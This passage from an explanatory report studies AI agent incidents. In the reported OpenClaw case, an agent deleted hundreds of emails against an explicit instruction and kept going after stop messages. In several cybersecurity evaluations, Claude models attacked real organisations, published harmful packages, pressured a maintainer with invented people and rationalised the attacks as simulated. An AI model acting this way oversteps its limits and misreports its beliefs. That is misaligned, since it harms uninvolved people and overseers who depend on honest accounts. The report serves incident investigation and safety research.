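An ordinary transcript may not show what the model had in front of it when it acted, because it can include messages that were no longer in the context window. An investigator who finds "ask before you delete anything" near the top of a transcript knows that the agent once received the rule, but not that the model still had it when it deleted something. To let investigators check, the harness has to save the exact input to each model call, including any summaries, and record when messages arrived and when actions began and ended. The test software in *τ²-Bench* keeps a similar history, with every action, observation and message on both sides.

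"Disregarded," in the last row of the table, still covers several possibilities besides defiance. The agent may have misunderstood the instruction, doubted that it came from the user, or prioritized something else, such as finishing the task.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to help with her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well on a low-stakes test inbox for weeks, but she reported that it deleted more than 200 emails when she connected it to her main inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. Windows Central's *Meta's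 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it there by killing all its processes.

These accounts depend on Yue's posts on X, so they don't independently confirm one another. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents the events as her report and states that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, but in a summary marked as AI-generated.

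The best documented part is that Yue told the agent to stop. JOPR's *When OpenClaw cleans your email inbox, and you cannot stop it* reports that she posted screenshots of the stop messages. The screenshots are good evidence that she sent the messages, but much weaker evidence of when the messages reached the model.

The cause is less certain. Yue said her main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction. This is plausible, but Windows Central also quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed something. A leftover instruction like that might have encouraged the agent to act without approval, with or without compaction.

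Compaction could explain why the agent began deleting emails, but it does not explain well why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop. Yue's stop messages were new, so an earlier compaction could not have removed them. They may have been queued behind running actions, they may have failed to reach the session, or the model may have read them and kept deleting. The inputs to the model calls that produced the deletions, and the times the stop messages arrived, would show which happened.

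As with Gemini CLI, the agent's own account afterwards is weak evidence. The screenshots also show the agent acknowledging that it had violated Yue's instructions and apologising, according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*), but Yue may simply have reminded it of those instructions.

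## Mistaking real systems for a simulation

An agent can notice the events around it and still be wrong about what kind of environment it is in. In 2026, several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security exercises that Anthropic had told them were simulated. The first public account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July and covers three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September.

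### A false statement in the prompt

All four incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking ability. Anthropic gave the model a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a secret (the "flag") from a target machine. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, a company called Irregular built all four environments. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments did have internet access, and neither company knew.

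The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. A model that believed it was offline could therefore reason that any machine it could reach was part of the exercise. That reasoning is sound if the model is in fact offline, but each response from a real machine was evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic concedes that the models might have behaved differently if it had told them they had internet access.

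People were slow to notice too. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. Anthropic found these three only in late July, when it searched 141,006 past runs after OpenAI reported an incident of its own. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The search missed the fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

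The table shows how each model interpreted its targets, according to its written reasoning. Anthropic now doubts that this reasoning fully reflected what the models knew. Security certificates are digital documents that websites use to prove their identity.

| Model | Signs that the systems were real | What the model concluded | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines that looked like unrelated cloud servers | The machines belonged to the exercise | The model used up its token budget |
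| Opus 4.7 | A live web application with 433 users | The company was real but part of the exercise | The application stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Genuine certificates and obstacles to opening accounts | The internet was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Genuine certificates and, later, a real company's name | The internet was a replica, until the model recognised the company | The model stopped its attack |

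### When the exercise became impossible

Two of the models looked for other machines because they had lost their targets. The early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model realised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort it, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

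It also kept searching and gained control of a machine belonging to an outside organisation. It changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. At one point it wrote that the machines it had found were probably random cloud servers unrelated to the exercise, but only about 1% of the passages in its reasoning raised this possibility.

In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos describes the model as "fundamentally confused about what is happening". That fairly describes its beliefs about whose machines it was attacking, but it had correctly understood that its target was out of reach and that the task was over. Its attempts to quit failed, although it could still have left other machines alone.

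The internal research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target for a different reason. The environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. Anthropic does not report that anyone had told the model about this limit. A machine that has reached its time limit looks much like one that has crashed or moved to an agent that gets no answer from it. If the model had known about the limit, it would have had good reason to think the exercise was over. Instead, it went looking for the target and reached the internet.

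The model spent roughly 50,000 tokens questioning whether this internet was real, and it ran tests. Some results, such as the genuine certificates, suggested that it was. But a well-known public data store was missing and some replies arrived faster than the model thought possible, which seemed to suggest a fake. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet.

When the model found neighbouring machines, it took them for other contestants' targets. It broke into one system and downloaded files. About 750 actions after discovering that its target was gone, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. It may have stopped by luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the run from that point.

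### Real systems that seemed to fit the exercise

Opus 4.7 still had a working target but could not find the flag there. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions before it searched more widely. The fictional company in the exercise had nearly the same name as a real one. The model found the real company's web application and wrote that the site and its users were real. It continued anyway because it could reach the application from the exercise network and the names matched. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.

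The same thing happened in three other runs. In all four, the model recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. It was wrong about having permission to attack the system, much like the agent that used the backup program's key after Marta had revoked the agent's own key.

Traces left by the runs may also have made the mistake more convincing. The model found accounts in the company's system such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF is short for capture the flag), which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. An agent could easily conclude from such an account that the organisers had prepared the system. Near the end of the run, the model reasoned that the exercise's creator had added one of the users as the flag.

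Mythos 5 decided to solve its exercise by publishing harmful code on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The obstacles it met should have made it suspicious. PyPI had protection against automated sign-ups, registering an email address required a phone number, and the model had no money to pay for a number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised at this stage that the exercise was no longer just an evaluation.

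The model came close to realising it as well. Early in the run, it wrote that the sign-up protection seemed like the real internet, and that publishing the code on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the organisations behind the security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the date on the systems, in 2026, as proof that somebody had staged them. (The text a language model learns from ends some time before people start using the model, so the correct date can look like the future.)

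Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check whether they are dangerous. Mythos 5 assumed the systems were scripted actors in the exercise. It used login details from one of them to enter that company's database, and was preparing another package when the session timed out.

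Most of the public information about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge them. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that case. It has also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate all four incidents. The report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026 is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

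### Tests with deliberate internet access

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* on 122 runs in which seven models attempted exercises on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, some of them aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A false statement about internet access can't explain the actions, because AISI deliberately gave the agents access, partly so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, and that AISI no longer enables internet access as standard.

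In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

Any mistake the agent made here was about the people, not the connection. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that the year was probably 2026 and that GitHub, which hosts the project, was "genuinely real". But the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the exercise was recreated, Mythos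 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked, that this would harm real people. A mistaken belief may therefore not be the main cause of the attacks.

In a number of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, which fits how Opus 4.6 and the research model behaved after they lost their targets. But in other runs, the agents acted this way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

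Confusion about what was real seems to have played a smaller part in OpenAI's incident. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Unlike the Claude models, which had used a connection that was open by accident, OpenAI's models had to defeat a barrier, which should have suggested to them that they were not supposed to be outside it.

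Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of that incident. None of the eight standard Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This suggests that a habit of cheating can be enough to produce such an attack, though it doesn't show what OpenAI's models believed.

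Other developers, including Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* connects an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark with weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. An agent can exploit such weaknesses without mistaking real systems for a simulation, so the number of incidents is weak evidence of how common that mistake is.

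### Why realistic tests make the error easy

Designers of security exercises usually include realistic details to find out what a model could do to a real network. As Anthropic points out, a realistic target is therefore not clear evidence that the target is real.

The belief update described earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent has read that it has no internet access, but still gives a 1% chance to being on the real internet. It then finds a convincing company website. On the real internet, it would expect to find such a site with probability 0.9. If the probability in a crude exercise is 0.05, the discovery raises the agent's estimate from 1% to about 15%. If the probability in a realistic exercise is 0.6, the estimate rises to only about 1.5%.

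To tell the real internet from a simulation, the agent needs evidence that the exercise's designers could not easily have produced. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of finding a genuine security certificate on the real internet and a 1% chance of finding one in the exercise. If it initially put the probability that it was on the real internet at 1%, finding a certificate would raise that to about 48%.

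Even this kind of evidence would not help an agent that thinks it may be in a perfect replica of the internet. A perfect replica would produce every observation with the same probability as the real internet, so no observation could count against the theory. The research model's theory was close to this. The best argument against such a theory is that it is implausible from the start, because copying the internet for one exercise would be an enormous job. When real companies installed Mythos 5's package, it similarly treated them as part of the simulation, though it could have taken the installs as a sign that the registry was real.

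Training may make the error more likely. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks. Many of these tasks take place on imitation websites or in other simulated settings. Anthropic suggests this may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

A habit that works well in training could work badly in use. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 95% of tests and 5% of real tasks. If 99% of its tasks are tests, as might be true in training, almost all of its suspicions are correct. If only 1% are tests, about 84% of its suspicions are wrong, even though the model is no worse at distinguishing tests from real tasks.

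Anthropic found training episodes in which models excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that the setting was simulated. These made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes and came mainly from computer-use tasks, some of which had no valid solution because of design faults. The model was right that the websites in these tasks were fake. However, the connection between these episodes and the incidents is uncertain, and Anthropic has not found a definite cause. In the kinds of task where this behaviour occurred, its rate late in training was 0.14% for Mythos 5 and 0.21% for Opus 5, a newer model that behaves much better in Anthropic's recreation of the incidents.

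### Taking a test for real use

The opposite error is to mistake a test for real use. The agent may then abandon a harmless exercise, which wastes a run and can lead testers to underestimate its abilities. If the exercise isn't sealed off, the agent might also contact a real person about an invented emergency. But testers often want this error, because they are trying to find out how the agent would behave in real use.

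Attacking a real system usually does far more harm than needlessly stopping an exercise. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the agent should stop whenever the chance that the system is real is more than about one in a thousand. By this standard, the 1% chance in the earlier example is enough to rule out attacking any machine that nobody has clearly assigned to the agent. An agent can therefore behave well without working out whether the internet is real, as long as it takes the possibility seriously.

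Evaluation awareness refers to a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, or its tendency to say that it is. The two are easy to confuse. A model that called everything a test would be right in every test and wrong in real use, so researchers who want to measure the ability need to know what the model says in both. The incidents provide a little evidence from real use, because the systems were real and the models mostly failed to say so or to draw the right conclusion.

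Anthropic's measurements, published in September 2026, come only from tests. Anthropic gave models capture-the-flag tasks on a simulated internet that could not be solved within the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every one of these harmful runs, the model described at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people or companies it met were bots or actors, much as in AISI's most serious case.

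Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their environment was simulated. The environments were all simulated, so the two models were right less often, but they also behaved better. Even when they did conclude that the environment was simulated, they were less likely than Mythos 5 to take severe actions.

The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and its messages may have revealed the simulation by reading like a language model's. The comparison between models is somewhat more reliable because they all faced the same kind of tester. Mythos 5 also stood out in newer results that Anthropic published in October. When Anthropic replayed AISI's most serious run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports.

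A model that suspects it is being tested may attack targets because it thinks they are unreal, as Mythos 5 apparently did, or it may behave better than it would in real use because it thinks somebody is judging its conduct. The second possibility makes the newer models' results harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

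Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that excuses an attack this way in a test may use the same excuse when its targets are real.

A model that habitually suspects a test could also misjudge real events that have nothing to do with hacking. Designers often build tests around emergencies, which are rare in ordinary work, so an emergency can look like evidence of a test. Suppose an agent that handles a company's email receives a message asking it to alert the manager that a warehouse is flooding. If the agent decides that this is probably a test and files the message away, the manager will not hear about the flood. The agent may be right that most messages of this kind are tests, but it should still pass the message on, because a false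 alarm would take a few minutes of the manager's time and a missed flood could ruin the company's inventory.

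## How investigators find out what an agent knew

While Mythos 5 was attacking real systems, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The transcript does not show that the model believed this. What it believed affects what a developer should fix. If the model was honestly mistaken, better information about its environment should have prevented the attack. If it knew the systems were real, or did not care, better information might have changed little.

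Anthropic has changed its view on this question. On 30 July 2026, only a week after beginning its review, it wrote that its models had acted under the false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It called this belief arguably reasonable, because the prompt had ruled out internet access. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a mismatch between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. Even then, it said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

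Anthropic seems to have told the US Congress much the same. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that it described the incidents to Congress as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said that it was conducting a more thorough analysis.

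Anthropic published that analysis on 9 September, a date that The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* confirms. The company now says it should not have made strong claims about its models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

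The new view is based on five methods: reading the model's reasoning, questioning it, showing it the evidence out of context, re-running edited transcripts and examining its internal activity. Anthropic applied them mainly to the three incidents it had disclosed in July, and gave the early Opus 4.6 incident only a preliminary assessment.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. Anthropic's main method was to read this reasoning alongside the model's actions. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the reasoning treated new evidence as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real 27% of the time. The model clearly took the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%.

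Anthropic also found five passages in which the model saw a sign that its environment was real and wrote that its next step would work either way. In one, it wrote that an online service worked fully, "simulated or real", and continued. These passages could mean that the model didn't care whether its environment was real, but they are weak evidence of that. It was not considering a harmful action in any of them, and whether a service is real hardly matters when the only question is whether it works.

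A chain of thought is better evidence of what a model considered than of what it didn't. When Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack, it had clearly considered that possibility. When it wrote nothing about this, it may have forgotten the possibility, dismissed it or taken it into account without writing it down. Anthropic acknowledges that models don't always express everything they think, and cites tests in Mythos 5's system card and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues.

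Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. To test this, they need to know independently what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to Mythos 5, but the results show that a model can explain its answer in detail without mentioning what decided it.

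Nobody had planted a hint in the incidents, so investigators had no independent record of why the models acted as they did. If a model wrote something like "this is a simulation", that might have been its reason for attacking, or a justification for an attack it was going to make anyway.

### Asking the model questions

Investigators can also ask the model what it knew. They cut the transcript at some point, add a message from a person, and collect the model's reply, as if somebody had interrupted the run. They can do this at hundreds of points without affecting the original run.

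Anthropic asked Mythos 5 throughout the transcript whether its actions might affect real systems. The percentages below are approximate because they come from a chart.

| Point in the run | Replies that acknowledged a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Just after the model decided to upload the package (around action 70) | 88% at the peak |
| Until about action 170 | 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
| From there to the first context compaction (about action 870) | 5% to 25% |
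| From there to the second compaction (about action 1,690), including publication of the package | Near 0% |
| After the second compaction | 40%, settling at 30% |

Anthropic takes the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. The later fall is harder to explain, because evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating. The model's own earlier statements were accumulating too, and may have outweighed that evidence. The second compaction probably removed many of those statements, and the jump after it is consistent with this explanation. But the first compaction had the opposite effect, so the effect of a compaction may depend heavily on what its summary includes.

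The answers also depend on the question. The model often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to a direct question about whether it was connected to the real internet. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of replies acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back such concerns when communicating with people. Asking for a private answer may instead suggest to the model that it has something to confess. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators could ask the same question in a run where the model had not interacted with any real systems. If private admissions doubled there too, the wording would explain the increase.

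Mythos 5 also changed its answers under pressure. In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that its target was real. The questioner pointed out that the model had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. The model called its 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. In 56% of such exchanges, the model withdrew its earlier admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

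Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This may be too strong, because a person can sincerely lower an estimate on reflection, and a model asked for a number may give one without having a settled belief. The direction of the change is still suspicious, because the question contained no new evidence about the target and only made a high estimate inconvenient.

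Leading questions can produce the opposite error. Anthropic told the internal research model that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of reality, then asked whether this was biased. The model conceded at least some bias in every reply, conceded it fully in 60% of them, and concluded in 28% that the environment was real. When Anthropic showed the older models' transcripts to Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, they admitted bias at or near 100% of the time. These admissions would be more informative if the models had also denied bias in transcripts where the reasoning was sound, but Anthropic reports no such comparison. Similarly, Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the real company's system, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it was not authorised.

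Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 replies, but carried on with the task in 210 of those 225, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do. A model that believed its targets were simulated could give the same answer and carry on, so these results aren't enough to show that the model was insincere.

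### Showing the evidence out of context

Anthropic also tested whether the models could recognise the evidence. It showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 incident by itself to a separate instance of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of real systems, whereas the model had judged about 1% that way during the run. For the research model, the test covered only the period when it was debating whether the internet was real. Separate instances judged that 66% of the evidence from that period pointed to the real internet. During the run, the model had labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and had taken no position on the other 7%.

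These results make it unlikely that the models lacked the knowledge to recognise real systems, but they do not establish how much of the gap is due to bias. The separate instances had to answer the question, while Mythos 5 could ignore it during the run and did so 27% of the time. That explains only a little of the gap, because among the outputs it classified, Mythos 5 treated fewer than 2% as real.

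A more serious problem is that the separate instances had not read the prompt telling Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access. If nobody has mentioned an exercise, an ordinary response from PyPI probably does come from the real PyPI, but the same response is weaker evidence of that in a realistic exercise. The difference between 79% and 1% therefore combines the effect of the prompt, which the model had some reason to trust, with the effect of the model's own earlier reasoning. Investigators could separate these effects by showing new instances the original prompt along with each output. If the new instances still judged most of the outputs to be real, the prompt could not be the main explanation.

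An agent can also go wrong by judging each piece of evidence in isolation. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that it is on the real internet, and each tool output is 1.1 times as likely there as in the exercise. A single output raises the probability to about 1.1%. Fifty independent outputs multiply the odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, which raises the probability to about 54%. An agent that dismisses each output as unconvincing and returns to its original estimate would stay at about 1%.

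### Re-running edited transcripts

Unlike the methods so far, which compare things the model wrote, resampling also tests what the model does. Investigators choose a point in a recorded run, edit the text before that point, and let the model continue from there many times. If the edit changes one thing and the model then acts differently, that thing probably influenced its actions.

Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to uploading the package. Some versions added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, and others added signs that they were fake. The figures are again approximate.

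| Change to the transcript | Reasoning said the target might be real | Model acted outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |

Signs that the target was real changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. If both columns describe the same runs, the model must have acknowledged that the target might be real and acted anyway in at least a third of the runs with those signs. In one of these runs, it wrote that the package registry looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". At an earlier point, before any harmful action, the model acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of runs, and the signs again had no clear effect.

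A more direct edit did change the model's behavior. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked instead for a simulated place to upload the package. The line gave the model more certainty and also stated the conclusion outright, so the model no longer had to interpret evidence. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

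Resampling also corrected a hopeful conclusion from July, when Anthropic pointed out that the research model, its most recent, stopped attacking a company once it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic later replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

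The research model's actions responded to its beliefs, or at least to what it wrote about them. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. Starting its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real made it back off every time, and starting with a statement that the internet was simulated stopped it from ever backing off. But a neutral opening also raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so inserted text can affect behaviour whatever it means.

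Resampling helped show whether Opus 4.7's attack on a company's system depended on what the model thought was real or on what it thought it was allowed to do. In 89% of follow-up answers, the model said the company was real. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old hardly changed how often the model acted against the system (about 69% before and 67% after). Clear signs that the model had no permission changed that rate much more.

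These experiments have limits. In replays of several turns, another Claude model invented the tool outputs, which may not match what a real system would have returned. Most of the original transcript stayed in place, so a model may have continued an attack partly because the text showed it already attacking. Language models classified most of the results, and Anthropic could not check every classification by hand. Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited versions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both.

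Even so, Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That is a reasonable way to avoid overinterpreting new techniques. But both depend on the model giving an accurate account of why it acted, and relying on the model's account led to the overconfident claims in July.

### Reading internal activations

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, could in principle show that the model represents a system as real even while it writes that the system isn't. Anthropic used two tools to interpret activations. A natural language autoencoder produces a paragraph describing what a set of activations seems to represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

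Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although there was no doubt in the surrounding text. For example, the model wrote that it was on a simulated page of the payment company Stripe, while the description mentioned a real Stripe checkout page. With the template lens, signs of uncertainty appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

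Anthropic calls these findings inconclusive on their own, and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the template lens scores only single words. The Stripe example also has an innocent explanation. A good imitation of a checkout page looks real, so the model might represent that appearance without believing that the page is real. Anthropic doesn't report the share of such descriptions in a run where every system was simulated, which would be a useful comparison.

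Anthropic also looked for signs that the models were rationalising, or inventing reasons for what they were going to do anyway. It examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". These answers did argue that the environment was simulated, so the descriptions may only summarise the text.

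The research model showed the same signal in 10 of the 210 replies in which it said it would not attack a real target but carried on. Anthropic found no reliable signal in replies where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This comparison doesn't rule out the innocent explanation either, because a reply in which the model says it is stopping contains no argument for continuing.

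### Knowledge, bias or indifference

At least three explanations fit the results for Mythos 5: it knew the systems were real, it failed to put the evidence together, or it did not care enough about whether they were real.

The best evidence that the model knew the systems were real comes from early in the run, when most of its replies acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. It also admitted more when it thought the operators would not read its answer. But a model can acknowledge a possible effect without knowing that the systems are real. The model also behaved differently after a plain statement that the host was on the public internet, which should not have happened if it already knew this and was willing to proceed. The statement might have had this effect if the model needed an excuse to proceed and the statement removed it, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model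 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and the model did not try to conceal what it had done.

A failure to combine evidence would explain why separate instances could recognise signs of reality that the model explained away during the run, and why a single unambiguous statement worked better than many suggestive details. This explanation fits the research model especially well. When Anthropic replayed the model's long debate about the internet, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When it saw only clear evidence that the internet was real, it interpreted this correctly and never attacked the real targets, although it then always looked for simulated ones.

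This explanation has two versions. The model may have a general habit, perhaps from training, of assuming that its environment is simulated, or it may favour whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. The research model's behaviour gives some support to the second version. When Anthropic gave it a way to end the exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A more direct test would be to give the model a task it could complete only if the systems were real. It would still call them simulated if it had a general habit, but would start calling them real if it favoured convenient conclusions.

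Mythos 5 attacked targets just as often when it wrote that they might be real, and indifference best explains this. The model also never tested systematically whether its environment was real. A few checks would have taken little effort compared with the possible harm, as with rereading a file that may have changed. The research model did run tests, though it misread the results. Mythos 5's attacks in the recreated AISI exercise also suggest indifference, because it carried them out despite admitting that they would harm real people.

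But Mythos 5 did respond to real harm in at least some form, since the plain statement ended its original plan. It seems to have treated harm as a reason to stop only once it was certain. An attack can do so much harm that even an honest estimate of a 5% chance of real harm is ample reason to stop.

Mythos 5 most likely interpreted the evidence with bias and disregarded the risk. The evidence that it secretly knew its target was real is much weaker. A better test would have the model list all the evidence and estimate the probability that its target is real before each risky action. If its estimate rose and it stopped, the earlier problem was probably a failure to combine evidence, but if it carried on, indifference would be more likely. Investigators could also alter the activations that seem to represent "this is real", instead of only reading them, and see whether the model's actions change.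 Anthropic does not report either experiment.

These explanations also depend on the model having beliefs stable enough to investigate. Anthropic writes that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning. If a model answers differently when a question is private, it may be hiding a belief, or it may have no single belief behind its answers.

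### Independent investigation

Anthropic chose the questions and edits in these experiments on its own models. The September assessment is more critical of the models than the July account, which makes it somewhat more credible. But it also includes reassuring conclusions, such as that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

Casar (2026), a member of Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurances about safeguards without the logs. He also complained that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments but said very little about their results. The September assessment does give detailed results, but outsiders cannot resample Mythos 5 or read its activations with only the published transcript.

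METR's investigation could go further, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), which METR published on 20 October, is separate from this investigation, as is METR's November report. The review relies only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although METR says that nothing was redacted and none of the conclusions were changed.

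According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants such investigations to establish how an agent's reasoning changed during an incident, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and to look for the causes in the model's training. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. With that access, the experts could add the comparisons missing from Anthropic's experiments, such as showing new instances of Mythos 5 the original prompt together with each tool output.

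## Whether a less informed agent defers more to people

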